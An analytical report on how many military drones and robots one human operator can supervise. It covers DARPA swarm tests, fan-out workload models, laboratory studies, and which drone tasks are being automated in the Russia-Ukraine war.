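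Perdix was a swarm in the sense used here, unlike multi-aircraft control. But its task was easier than a Reaper mission, because the drones carried no weapons and nobody had to watch 100 live videos or talk to troops on the ground about each one. A high number of robots per person in such a test is therefore weak evidence of how many armed drones the same person could supervise. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later pursued even larger groups of small robots in a programme called OFFSET.

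Another DARPA programme, CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), aimed at missions closer to real combat. It was meant to let one mission commander supervise a group of drones that found, tracked and attacked targets together, even where the enemy jammed communications. In a test in the Arizona desert in early 2019, six real drones flew alongside simulated ones. The commander set the objectives and watched progress on a map. When the testers cut communications, the drones carried on with the plan and divided the remaining tasks among themselves.

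CODE shows most clearly how the operator's job had changed since 2005. A Predator pilot using multi-aircraft control still piloted the aircraft, moving from one to the next. The CODE commander supervised the drones and did not need a constant link to every drone. But the mission tested this only under controlled conditions, and the targets and many of the threats were simulated.

### Fighters, ground vehicles and ships

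The US Air Force now plans to have fighter pilots direct drones while flying their own aircraft. The drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, are jet-powered and will fly with crewed fighters, carrying extra missiles or sensors. In March 2023, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that planners were assuming 1,000 of them, two for each of 200 future fighters and 300 F-35s.

The idea goes back at least to the 2009 flight plan, which includes the loyal wingman, a drone that accompanies a crewed aircraft. In 2014, U.S. Air Force planners wrote that "controlling" such a drone could mean assigning it tasks rather than flying it. They imagined formations of up to four aircraft, but added that rules and technology did not yet allow efficient use across all missions.

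At two drones per fighter, the planned ratio is half an operator per robot. This is lower than the Reaper's two operators per aircraft, but the figures are hard to compare because a Reaper pilot has nothing else to fly, whereas the pilot of a single-seat F-35 has to fly the fighter and avoid the enemy while directing two drones. But the fighter pilot would be in the air anyway, so the drones might add no operators. Kendall's figure was an assumption for planning and budgets, not a measurement of how many drones a fighter pilot can handle. The first prototypes flew only in 2025.

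The ratio stayed higher for ground robots. In a 2020 trial in Colorado, the US Army tested robotic combat vehicles, armed ground robots that soldiers controlled from converted Bradley fighting vehicles. Each robot had two operators, one to drive it and one to handle its sensors and gun. A Predator also had two, but this count leaves out the crew of the control vehicle. Driving remained a full-time job because a ground vehicle meets ditches, trees and walls every few seconds, while a drone at high altitude has little to run into. The Army halted the programme in 2025.

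The US Navy started from a worse ratio, with a whole team for each unmanned system. AFCEA's magazine article *Military Considers the Human Factor in Independent Robots* describes the goal as one operator per system, or one for several. The article dates from when the Navy was introducing its littoral combat ships, which were to carry few people and many robots. In it, Marc Steinberg of the Office of Naval Research explained why a mixed group is harder to supervise than a uniform one. An underwater vehicle may be out of contact for hours, while a drone may be in constant contact. If something goes wrong, a drone can reach a safe area quickly, but a boat may take much longer.

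Manufacturers outside the United States are also promoting one-to-many control. In 2026, the Israeli drone maker Aeronautics said it had demonstrated a single operator controlling several drones, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*. The demonstration could be compared with the 2023 Reaper test if Aeronautics published how many drones the operator controlled, who operated the sensors, and whether the operator had to handle more than one event at a time.

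### Plans, tests and service compared

The table lists the cases by year. Only the rows marked "service" describe real missions, and the largest numbers of robots per person all come from tests.

| Year | System | People | Robots | Who is counted | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Small drones, California | 1 | 3 | Pilot | Test |
| 2005 | Predator, multi-aircraft control | 5 | 4 | Pilot and sensor operators | Test |
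| 2006 | Predator, multi-aircraft control | 4 | 3 | Pilot and sensor operators | Service, one squadron in training |
| 2009 | Predator, normal crew | 2 | 1 | Pilot and sensor operator | Service |
| 2009 | Reaper, multi-aircraft control | 250 | 50 on patrol | Pilots for all shifts | Plan for 2012, not met |
| 2015 | Naval Postgraduate School drones | 1 | 50 | Person giving commands | Test |
| 2016 | Perdix | No clear figure | About 100 | Jet crews and ground team | Test |
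| 2017 | Predator or Reaper patrol | About 200 | 4, with 1 on station | Operators and support personnel | Service |
| 2019 | CODE | 1 | 6, plus simulated drones | Mission commander | Test |
| 2020 | Robotic combat vehicle | 2 | 1 | Driver and gunner of the robot | Test |
| 2023 | Collaborative Combat Aircraft | 1 | 2 | Pilot of a single-seat fighter | Plan |
| 2023 | Reaper, special operations | 1 crew | 3 | Crew at the controls | Test |
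| 2026 | Aeronautics drones | 1 | More than 1 | Operator | Manufacturer's demonstration |

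## How many robots can one person control?

There is no fixed limit on how many robots one person can control. In experiments, some people have had trouble keeping six robots busy, while others have directed more than a hundred. The number varies mainly because some robots need far more individual attention than others, and a simple formula helps explain this effect.

### The fan-out formula

Fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle well, depends on two lengths of time. The neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before it performs too poorly. The interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, give the original formula, which they credit to a researcher named Olsen:

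fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a ground robot can search a street by itself for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of instructions. The operator can instruct 60/20 = 3 other robots before the first one needs help again. Counting the first robot, the fan-out is 4.

In practice, robots often have to wait because the operator is still busy with another robot or needs a moment to work out what this one has been doing. Cummings and co-workers later added this wait time (WT) to the model, so that fan-out becomes NT/(IT + WT) + 1. With ten seconds of waiting per robot, fan-out falls from four to 60/(20 + 10) + 1 = 3.

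Giving one command to several robots has a much larger effect. If one 20-second command serves five robots, the interaction time falls to 4 seconds per robot, and the formula without waiting gives 60/4 + 1 = 16. This is a little low because the formula assumes that the operator deals with the robots one after another. If all five receive the command together, the operator can control four groups of five, or 20 robots. But most of the gain disappears if the operator still needs ten seconds to find out what each robot is doing. Fan-out is then 60/(4 + 10) + 1, or about 5.

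### Assumptions that fail in combat

The formula describes an operator who turns to each robot exactly when it needs help and leaves as soon as the robot can work alone. Whetten and colleagues call this a severe limitation, because real operators get distracted or stay with a robot longer than necessary. They also note that measurements of neglect and interaction time vary widely.

Real robots can also need attention at the same time. In the example with four robots, each needs the operator for 20 of every 80 seconds, or a quarter of the time. If these needs arose independently and at random, two or more robots would need the operator at once about 26% of the time. In combat they are not independent, because one ambush or jammer can affect all four robots together. The last robot then waits 60 seconds for the operator, and the enemy may destroy it in that time.

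Some tasks also take the operator longer than others. Suppose one of the four robots finds what may be an enemy vehicle, and the operator spends three minutes deciding whether to strike it. The other three can work alone for at most one minute, so each then waits at least two minutes for help. If rubble or jamming also cuts the neglect time from 60 seconds to 20, fan-out falls from 4 to 2, probably just when the operator is busiest.

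Robots that have to work closely together need even more attention. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, explain that an operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots if they work independently, but faster if they need careful coordination. In their example, two vehicles push a box by its corners, and the operator has to keep switching between them to move the box and keep it straight, so every command to one vehicle creates work with the other.

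The operator may also have another job to do. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a research review for the US Army, describes an experiment in which people worked as gunners, finding and shooting targets, while answering occasional messages and looking after one ground robot. Performance fell when several of these tasks were demanding at once. If the robot was partly autonomous, people could concentrate on the other work and step in only when necessary. Even one robot can therefore be too many for someone who is already busy, which matters for the plan to have fighter pilots direct drones.

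### Limits found in the laboratory

Laboratory studies found limits between about three and 16 robots per person when each robot needed its own instructions. In an early study, Olsen and Wood had people send simulated robots to different goals in a search task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) reports that extra robots brought little benefit beyond about eight, a point known as the fan-out plateau. Olsen and Wood thought that where the plateau fell would depend heavily on the task.

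Missiles in flight need less attention than robots searching a building. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) asked people to supervise simulated missiles and redirect them to new targets, while messages interrupted them at a slow or fast pace. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, performance began to suffer at about 16 missiles. Studies of air traffic controllers had found a similar limit of 17 aircraft. People under time pressure also tended to redirect a missile that was good enough instead of looking for the best one. This may be a sensible way to cope, but some decisions got worse even when the operator seemed to be keeping up.

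RUSI cites a 2007 study that put the limit at five vehicles per person. Cummings and Guerlain published their figure of 16 the same year, so better technology probably doesn't explain the difference. The amount of manual work is a more likely explanation, because Chen and colleagues report that people could often supervise fewer vehicles when they had to do more by hand.

Whetten and colleagues measured how many of their available robots people actually used. They recruited 48 people without previous experience; 16 worked alone and 32 worked in pairs. In the easier version of the task, each person or pair had six simulated robots to find bombs in five buildings. The robots could drive themselves to a chosen point, but close to a bomb most people steered them by hand, following colours on the screen that grew stronger near the bomb. Every 30 seconds, the researchers counted the robots under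 active control. People working alone averaged about 3.5 of the six, while each member of a pair averaged about 2.2.

The pairs found about seven bombs in 20 minutes, compared with five for a person alone. Doubling the number of operators did not double the number of bombs found, partly because there were only six robots and five buildings to share. The harder version had 14 robots, including eight that searched for mines outdoors. In this version, each member of a pair answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than a person working alone did, and reported less mental effort. In many pairs, one person took the mines and the other the bombs, and the pairs that specialised more tended to find more mines.

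The people working alone had a higher fan-out, but those in pairs had more attention to spare. An army that looks only at robots per person would prefer operators to work alone, even though pairs would probably cope better with a surprise. Whetten and colleagues also ran a computer simulation, which suggested that operators may achieve more when they work below their maximum capacity.

These limits do not apply when every robot obeys the same command. Becker and colleagues put a game online in which players used the arrow keys to make between one and 500 simulated robots push a block through an S-shaped maze. All the robots received the same signal, so steering 500 took no more work than steering one. Players finished fastest with about 130 robots, possibly because of the relative sizes of the robots, the block and the obstacles.

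In another version of the game, players were faster when the screen showed only the robots' average position and spread than when it showed every robot. Some early testers found following 100 robots separately overwhelming. But these robots had a very simple job and no enemy. Robots that must all move in the same direction would be of little use for searching five buildings at once.

### One commander and a hundred robots

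The most detailed evidence from outside the laboratory comes from DARPA's OFFSET programme, which tested its robots in mock towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, answer the question in their title with an emphatic yes. They measured the workload of the people commanding the robots of one team, led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN, during the final exercise at the US Army's Fort Campbell in November 2021. The three researchers themselves came from two of the organisations in that team.

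The team used small drones and wheeled ground robots that cost between about $750 and $3,900 each, and added simulated robots to make the swarm larger. The mission was to search the town for information, use it to find an important target and secure it. Tags on walls, roofs and boxes stood for civilians, enemies, explosives and intelligence, and the robots read the tags with their cameras. Some tags could disable a robot by Bluetooth, and some required several robots to act on them at the same time.

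The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that displayed a three-dimensional model of the town and the robots in it. Commanders gave most orders to groups of robots. Before a mission, the team planned many actions, which the commander could start all at once or in stages. The commander could also order a new action, such as searching the outside of a building, and let the software choose suitable robots nearby. The robots then found their own routes. In engineers.scot's *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024), Adams compares the commander to a quarterback in American football, who selects a "play" and makes minor adjustments.

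Only two people served as commander. Both had been developing the system since 2017 and used its controls for three to eight hours a week. Their results show what experts can do with a system they know thoroughly, but are weak evidence of how a soldier would perform after a few weeks of training.

To measure workload, the researchers had each commander wear a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and put a noise meter on the table. Every five seconds, software used these data to estimate overall workload, combining mental, physical, visual, hearing and speech demands. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. McGrogan and Schneider's Predator model also used a threshold of 60, but on a different scale, so the scores are not directly comparable. About every ten minutes, the commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

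Over 12 shifts, the researchers obtained 12,181 usable scores, of which 377, or 3.1%, were in the overload range. That is about half an hour in 17 hours. The paper gives 3.2%, apparently because it divides by the number of normal scores instead of the total. Four shifts had no overload, and a third of the overload scores came from a single shift.

That shift was on 16 November, when official visitors came to watch. The team tried to launch all 91 of its real robots at once and to keep as many as possible moving for the first half hour. The robots blocked each other's paths, and the commander began clearing the jams by hand earlier than usual instead of waiting for the robots to clear them. In the first 35 minutes, 16% of the scores were in the overload range, compared with 5% during the rest of the shift.

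The longest continuous overload happened the next day and lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. The mobile network kept failing, and the commander was struggling to get orders through to a swarm that the team had just restarted with only 30 simulated robots. About half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 simulated robots at work and the scores were mostly normal, so the number of robots can hardly have caused the overload.

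In an interview after the exercise, the other commander described feeling "red lined" when they could no longer trust the software to choose the robots. The software was assigning tasks to both real and simulated robots, so the commander had to pick out simulated drones one by one. Launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered the safety crew nearby.

On the last day, the two commanders directed the robots together, each taking half of the team's area. The researchers measured the workload of only one of them, who never reached the overload threshold. This fits Whetten and colleagues' finding that a second operator creates spare capacity, but network failures kept many of the robots from launching that day, which may also have reduced the workload.

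The workload scores are rough estimates. The researchers couldn't use their eye tracker with the headset, so they estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a simpler task, which would miss moments when the commander had too much to look at. The noise meter failed during every shift, and speech data were missing from several. Stress may have inflated the scores, because the software could have counted the faster heart rate and breathing it causes as physical effort. The commanders rated their own workload at 33 out of 100 on average, well below the software's average of about 47.

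On the visitors' day, the commander used 103 different robots during the shift, some of them simulated. The number in use at any moment rose and fell sharply, because the real drones had to return for new batteries after 10 to 20 minutes and the pretend enemies disabled many robots soon after launch. Simulated robots were easier to direct because they couldn't block one another.

Many other people worked alongside the commander. They set out the robots, changed the batteries, ran the software that passed on the commands and watched for accidents. One person walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive disabled drones. Another told the commander which plans and actions to start, so the commander did not make all the decisions alone. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions. But fan-out depends on how well the robots perform, and the workload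 scores measure only strain.

The defence company Northrop Grumman led the other OFFSET team. Taranta and colleagues, who work for the company, report that one user controlled 174 of its robots in November 2021, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. Like the Raytheon team's, this was a demonstration by the developer. In the same paper, Taranta and colleagues attribute an earlier record, the flight of 50 drones at the Naval Postgraduate School, to a team of two. If they are right, the ratio was 25 drones per person rather than 50.

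In another interface from the programme, described in *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022), the user drew on a touchscreen to show how the ground robots should spread out. The system turned the drawing into a target distribution for the whole swarm and sent it to every robot. Drawing takes about the same effort for a hundred robots as for ten, as long as the user doesn't need to check on each one.

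### When the number of robots changes

The OFFSET commanders had to cope with robots constantly dropping out and returning. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested whether such changes make a swarm harder to watch. They recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. In each clip, one drone disappeared, and the viewer had to report its colour and then rate the workload from 1 to 7.

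For the first 16 people, the number of drones ranged from 4 to 20 and changed by at most two from one clip to the next. These small changes had little effect on accuracy but did affect how hard the task felt. For example, watching 12 drones tended to feel harder after a clip with 14 than after a clip with 10. People seemed to carry over some of the strain from the clip with more drones.

The other 18 people watched between 8 and 24 drones, with larger jumps between clips. When the number changed by eight, the carry-over in workload disappeared, but accuracy fell after an increase and improved after a decrease. Hunt and colleagues suspect that a big change causes a kind of mental reset. Their evidence is mixed, because they predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from its usual level, and it moved less. They report no significance tests, so some differences between these small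 groups may be due to chance.

The experiment tested a different part of the operator's job than OFFSET did. Hunt and colleagues tested untrained people who had to keep track of every drone, while Adams and colleagues studied two experts who mostly dealt with groups of robots. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software can do most of the watching, and that a real operator would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

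The finding about sudden increases could still matter in combat. If one operator is killed or loses contact, a colleague may have to take over all of that person's robots at once. Handing them over in small batches might be easier on the colleague, but the robots in later batches would have no operator until their turn came.

### Why a hundred robots can be easier than five

The table lists the experiments roughly by how much individual attention each robot needed, starting with the most.

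| Experiment | The operator's work | Number of robots |
|---|---|---|
| Whetten and colleagues, one person with six robots | Steering by hand near a bomb | About 3.5 in use |
| Olsen and Wood | Giving each robot a goal | Little benefit beyond about 8 |
| Cummings and Guerlain | Choosing which missile to redirect | Performance suffered at about 16 |
| Adams and colleagues | Starting group actions and solving problems | About 100 in a shift, some simulated |
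| Becker and colleagues | Sending one command to all robots | Fastest with about 130 |

The experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but the fan-out example shows how one person could manage 100 robots in groups but not five robots with separate tasks. In that example, a command takes 20 seconds and the robots then work alone for 60 seconds. Five robots with separate tasks need 100 seconds of attention in every 80-second cycle, so the operator falls behind. A hundred robots in four groups of 25 need only four commands, which take 80 seconds, so the operator can just keep up.

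This works only as long as few robots need individual help. If the operator divides the 100 robots into two groups of 50, the commands take 40 seconds and leave 40 seconds free in each cycle. That is enough to help two robots for 20 seconds each, but if a third needs help, the operator falls behind again. So no more than 2% of the robots can need help in any 80 seconds. A larger swarm produces more breakdowns, jams and lost links, but the operator could still help only two robots per cycle, so with 200 robots the limit would be 1%.

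The OFFSET commanders had similar difficulties. Their workload rose when they had to free blocked robots, fix a failing connection or select robots one by one. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006) had warned of this problem in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, written for a NATO research group. They called automation brittle because its designers cannot foresee every situation, and argued that an abnormal event would inevitably overload an operator who had come to rely almost completely on the automation. The network at Fort Campbell failed by accident, but a real enemy would attack an operator's network and try to create many problems at once.

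OFFSET also made it much easier to tell civilians from enemies than it would be in war. When a robot read a tag, the software looked up in a list whether it stood for a civilian or an enemy. Real people don't carry such tags. If 20 robots each found a possible target and the commander had to judge each one separately, grouping the robots would save very little time.

Hunt and colleagues consider a universal limit on swarm size impractical because the number depends on the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour. An armed force could still estimate a limit for a particular mission by running exercises with jamming and losses, and recording how often robots needed individual help and how long that help took. It should then plan for the busiest minutes rather than the average. The OFFSET commanders were overloaded about 3% of the time across all shifts, but five times as often during the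 half hour when the visitors were watching.

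## Which parts of the operator's work can be automated?

Software can now fly a drone to an area, keep it clear of other drones and steer it through the last moments of an attack on a target a person has chosen. It is much less reliable at identifying objects and coordinating large groups, and people still do most of the work on the ground.

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* concluded on 2 June 2025 that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI-equipped drones at scale. It distinguished narrow tasks that software can learn in advance, such as locking on to a target, from the ability to adapt to new situations. Some of the narrow tasks have since become routine.

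### Take-off and landing

To automate takeoff, software keeps the drone level as it climbs to a set height. Landing is harder because the software also has to find a safe spot and judge the drone's height as it comes down. According to RUSI, developers have worked on automatic landing since the 2000s. RUSI also credits open-source flight software with making Operation Spiderweb possible, the 2025 attack in which Ukraine sent 117 partly autonomous drones against Russian bombers.

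The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, still listed automatic take-off and landing among its next challenges in March 2026, according to The Straits Times. By November, groups of Ukrainian cargo drones were taking off one after another and flying to a chosen point, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026). The ministry does not mention automatic landing.

Some drones don't need a pilot for take-off or landing. A catapult launches Russia's V2U, and the attack version never lands. The reconnaissance version comes down by parachute, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by CSIS, a Washington research centre. Somebody still has to put the drone on the catapult, and to collect the reconnaissance version afterwards and replace its batteries. Automatic take-off therefore saves the pilot time but does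 little to reduce the rest of the launch team's work.

### Navigation without satellite signals

When jamming blocks satellite navigation, a drone can estimate its position from its own movements. Its sensors measure each turn and change of speed, and the computer adds these up from a known starting point. Small errors add up too, so the drone occasionally needs to check its position against the ground.

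One check compares the camera image with stored pictures of the landscape. American Tomahawk cruise missiles used this method in the 1980s, as the Molfar Intelligence Institute (2026) points out in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*. Another measures the rise and fall of the ground with a laser and compares the profile with a map. RUSI analysts explain in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* that this works if the drone flies low and level, as the V2U does. Both checks work poorly where the ground has few features. Shelling or snow can also make stored pictures out of date, so people have to keep the maps current.

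In the Ukrainian cargo system, the operator marks an area on a map and the software plans a route for every drone. The ministry says that the drones don't need GPS and are invulnerable to electronic warfare, but also that secure communications help them navigate, so they apparently still depend on radio to some extent. One of the first units to use the system regularly, the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry doesn't give the number of drones or crews before and after, so the software may not account for the whole increase.

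The operator of this system takes manual control only in the final minutes of a flight. If the flight lasts 20 minutes and the operator flies the last four, one person could handle five drones arriving four minutes apart, which matches the fan-out formula (16/4 + 1 = 5). If all five arrived together, four would have to wait.

### Keeping the radio link

Software can manage transmissions so that nearby drones interfere less with each other. It can also run a mesh network, in which each drone relays messages for the others. RUSI reports that people once dismissed launching groups of drones from ground or sea robots as too difficult because the signals would collide, but that better software has changed this.

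Live video is still difficult to send over long distances. High-definition links can suddenly degrade after a few kilometres, so many flights need a relay on the ground or in the air, although newer equipment reaches 10 km or more. Mesh networks are also hard to enlarge, because each relay on a shared channel uses more airtime. A message that passes through three other drones has to be transmitted four times. Some Ukrainian analysts told The Economist in March 2026 that mature swarms of tens of drones were still two or three years away, largely because of this problem.

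A drone can also be built to manage without a link. The V2U's designers have gone back and forth on this:

- V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network. Ukrainian military intelligence had found one with a Ukrainian SIM card, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).
- Those recovered in October and November had no modem at all, CSIS found.
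- In February 2026, UNITED24 Media reported that V2Us were carrying Chinese mesh modems.

Without a modem, the drone has no control signal for the enemy to jam, but nobody can call it back either. A mesh modem could connect the drones to each other, to an operator, or to both, so the addition of one does not prove that a person has regained control.

When a drone that needs a link loses it, the software can follow a fallback plan, such as turning back or taking another route. RUSI considers this fairly easy to build. People still have to move antennas, send up another relay and find out why the link failed.

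### Avoiding collisions

The simplest way to prevent collisions is to plan routes that keep the drones apart, as the Ukrainian cargo system does, but this stops working when a drone has to leave its route.

Robots can also announce their next move. In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) simulated robots on a grid. Before moving, each robot announced the square it wanted and waited briefly. If another robot was already there or had claimed the square, the first robot waited or found another way. In the simulation, these safety messages always arrived, even when the researchers blocked other messages. Real jamming would block them too, so real drones also need sensors that detect their neighbours.

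A rule that prevents crashes can still produce a traffic jam, like the ones the OFFSET commander had to clear by hand. Drones from different units also need coordination, and Ukrainian operators do much of it themselves. They use Mission Control, an application in Ukraine's Delta battlefield software, to plan flights and avoid hitting their own side.

### Dividing tasks by exchanging bids

Suppose three drones have to search three areas, with these flight times in minutes:

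| Drone | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 6 |

An obvious method is to assign the shortest flight first. A goes to area 1 (2 minutes), C takes the shortest remaining flight, to area 2 (5 minutes), and B gets area 3 (7 minutes), for a total of 14 minutes. The best assignment sends A to area 2 (4 minutes), B to area 1 (3 minutes) and C to area 3 (6 minutes), for a total of 13. A and C together fly three minutes longer than under the first method, but B flies four minutes less.

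A computer can check all six ways to assign three drones to three areas, one drone per area. For ten drones and ten areas, there are more than 3.6 million possible assignments, although efficient methods don't need to check each one. The larger difficulty in war is that a central computer needs a link to every drone and becomes a single point of failure.

The drones can instead hold an auction, using a method that its inventor, Bertsekas, describes in *Auction Algorithms*. Each area has a price, measured here in minutes, which starts at zero. A drone chooses the area with the lowest sum of flight time and price. It then raises that area's price by the difference between its lowest and second-lowest sums, plus a small fixed amount, here 0.25 minutes. A drone that loses its area bids again.

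| Bidder | Area 1, time plus price | Area 2, time plus price | Area 3, time plus price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 9 | A takes area 1; its price rises to 2.25 |
| B | 5.25 | 8 | 7 | B takes area 1 from A; its price rises to 4.25 |
| A | 6.25 | 4 | 9 | A takes area 2; its price rises to 2.5 |
| C | 10.25 | 7.5 | 6 | C takes area 3; its price rises to 1.75 |

The drones reach the 13-minute division after four bids. How much a drone raises the price depends on how much it would lose by going elsewhere. B outbids A for area 1 because A has a good alternative and B doesn't. Without the extra 0.25, two drones could compete forever for equally good areas without raising the price. Bertsekas proves that if all times are whole numbers, the result is the best possible as long as the extra amount is less than one divided by the number of drones.

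The drones still need the current prices and a record of which drone holds each area. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents two methods that need no central auctioneer. In the simpler one, each drone keeps its own list of the best bids and winners, sends changes to its neighbours and replaces an entry when it receives a better bid. If the drones bid only their flight times, however, A wins area 1, C wins area 2 and B gets area 3, which is the 14-minute division again. Exchanging bids therefore does not guarantee the best result.

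### When messages are lost

The price auction can cope with late messages, but it can fail when a message is lost. Suppose B takes area 1 from A, but A never receives the message. Both then fly to area 1 and search it. Areas 2 and 3 are still free. C would need five minutes for area 2 and six for area 3, so it takes area 2, and no drone searches area 3.

Lott and Honary measured how often such problems arise with four simulated robots and ten targets. With perfect communication, a more advanced bidding method settled on a stable division of the targets in 98 of 100 trials. When half the messages were lost at random, it found a complete division without duplicates in 35 trials and kept to it in only nine. *CC-OPI* (2026), a paper on dividing tasks among drones, also reports that such methods perform substantially worse once communication falls below the level they need.

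In another method, every robot calculates the whole division of work for itself. This gave a stable result in all 100 trials, but the test favoured the method because all the robots started with the same correct information and did not need to exchange messages. In a separate test, the robots moved around and depended on messages to learn which targets the others had reached. When communication was poor, robots using this method made an average of about 1.7 repeat visits per mission.

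Those repeat visits added little travel. With 40% of messages lost, the longest distance travelled by any robot rose from about 22 steps to 25. That delay is tolerable in a search, but a repeated attack could waste a weapon or hit people who have come to help the wounded.

A person also has to decide what makes a division best. Lott and Honary found that some methods did better at shortening the longest route, which would matter to an operator who needs every area searched quickly. Others did better at reducing total travel, which would matter to an operator who is short of batteries.

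### Brimstone and the V2U's coloured wings

Weapons can also divide targets among themselves without negotiating. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, which entered service more than 20 years ago, uses a simple order when troops fire several at once. The first missile attacks the target with the highest priority, the second attacks the next one, and so on. This avoids sending every missile at the same target, but with this rule alone, the most important target survives if the first missile misses.

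According to The Economist, the V2U's colour-coded queue is meant to ensure that when one drone misses a target, the next takes it over. This fails when a drone loses sight of the one ahead.

Suppose red, orange, yellow and green drones are to attack targets 1 to 4 in that order, and smoke hides red from orange. Orange cannot tell whether red is still on course or the enemy has shot it down. Orange moves up and attacks target 1, yellow moves up to target 2 and green to target 3. This is the right decision if red has been shot down, but if red is still on course, two drones attack target 1 and none attacks target 4.

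It is not certain that the V2U works this way. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist who has inspected recovered V2Us, described drones that used the colours to recognise each other and stay in formation. CSIS says visual coordination fits the drones' behaviour but stresses that this is an inference.

Radio allows more flexible rules. Nemyx, software from the American company Auterion, lets drones attack in order of priority and reassigns a lost drone's target to another drone. In April, *Russia Develops Swarm Technology For Attack Drones* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported a test by the state corporation Rostec in which one operator controlled up to ten drones. The developers claimed that the drones could decide the order of attack and choose which of them would check the damage. According to Infostart's *Újfajta halálosztóval rukkoltak elő az oroszok* (2026), which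 relays a report by the Russian news agency TASS, a human operator confirmed the target and the tests took place on a firing range.

### Recognising objects

Developers train software to recognise objects by giving it many labelled images, until it can mark likely tanks, lorries or people in new ones. A method called YOLO, introduced in 2015, more than doubled the speed of recognition, according to RUSI. The V2U reportedly uses a later version. Recognition software can also help people at headquarters. Ukraine's Vezha system, for example, uses software called Avengers to point out possible targets in drone video.

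Armoured vehicles and howitzers are fairly easy for software to recognise because they look like little else on the battlefield. Calibre Defence points out that the civilian vehicles both armies use for transport are harder. In May 2025, Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us had attacked vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market in the village of Velykyi Burluk. Long War Journal suggests that the software may have been unable to distinguish civilian from military targets, or that its programmers may have set it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets.

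Even a fairly accurate system can produce many false alarms when military targets are rare. Suppose a drone passes 10 military and 200 civilian vehicles. Its software recognises 90% of the military ones and mistakes 5% of the civilian ones for military. It reports nine real targets and ten false ones, so more than half of its reports are wrong. Somebody has to check the reports, and a single picture may not be enough.

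The enemy also tries to disguise targets from the recognition software. *Камуфляж «зебри»* (Chapple, 2026, Radio Svoboda) describes Russian vehicles with zebra-like stripes meant to confuse Ukrainian drones. A pattern missing from the training images can make recognition less effective, so people have to collect new images and retrain the software. The Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt has automated part of this work with a system that retrains recognition software on images from the user's drones.

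### Following a chosen target

Following a target is easier to automate than recognising it. The operator marks an object on the screen, and the software tracks it from one image to the next and steers the drone towards it. The software can do this without identifying the object as a tank or a tractor. If jamming cuts the link to the operator during the final approach, the drone can continue on its own.

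Automatic targeting was still unreliable in mid-2025. Video from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet drone locking on to an armoured vehicle and then hitting a pile of debris. In May 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said it struggled with moving targets. The manufacturer also said that an FPV drone's camera could not recognise a target from 500 metres. A Ukrainian operator interviewed by Euromaidan Press also said the technology struggled with moving vehicles. Both armies were turning to fibre-optic drones instead.

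This job has changed most since then. The newsletter Trench Art reports that Ukraine began using such guidance on a large scale in short-range FPV drones in 2025 and in longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. Forces News' *Ukraine is winning the AI drone race* also reports growing evidence of large-scale use. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, suppliers helped by selling the software separately, so that it could fit many kinds of drone.

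Russia has done much the same with the Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood. All versions now in mass production have basic target-following software, and Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025. The software follows contrast and movement, so the operator still has to choose the target and can't correct a mistake once the link is lost.

### Which of the 2025 doubts remain?

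The Institute for the Study of War expected cheap FPV drones to remain dominant over the following months because more advanced AI drones cost more. Manufacturers have since put a small amount of AI into the cheap drones. The institute's claim that neither side used AI drone technology at scale is therefore out of date for AI that follows a target. But its forecast that AI would first take over specific tasks has held up well.

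Autonomous target selection has also advanced further than the institute could confirm. It had early reports of 30 to 50 V2Us a day, flying in test groups of two to six. CSIS concluded in 2026 that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". That September, the Russian state outlet RT quoted Beskrestnov as saying that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in this field and that Russian drones could identify a soldier by his weapon. RT has an interest in promoting that view, although Beskrestnov advises the Ukrainian side.

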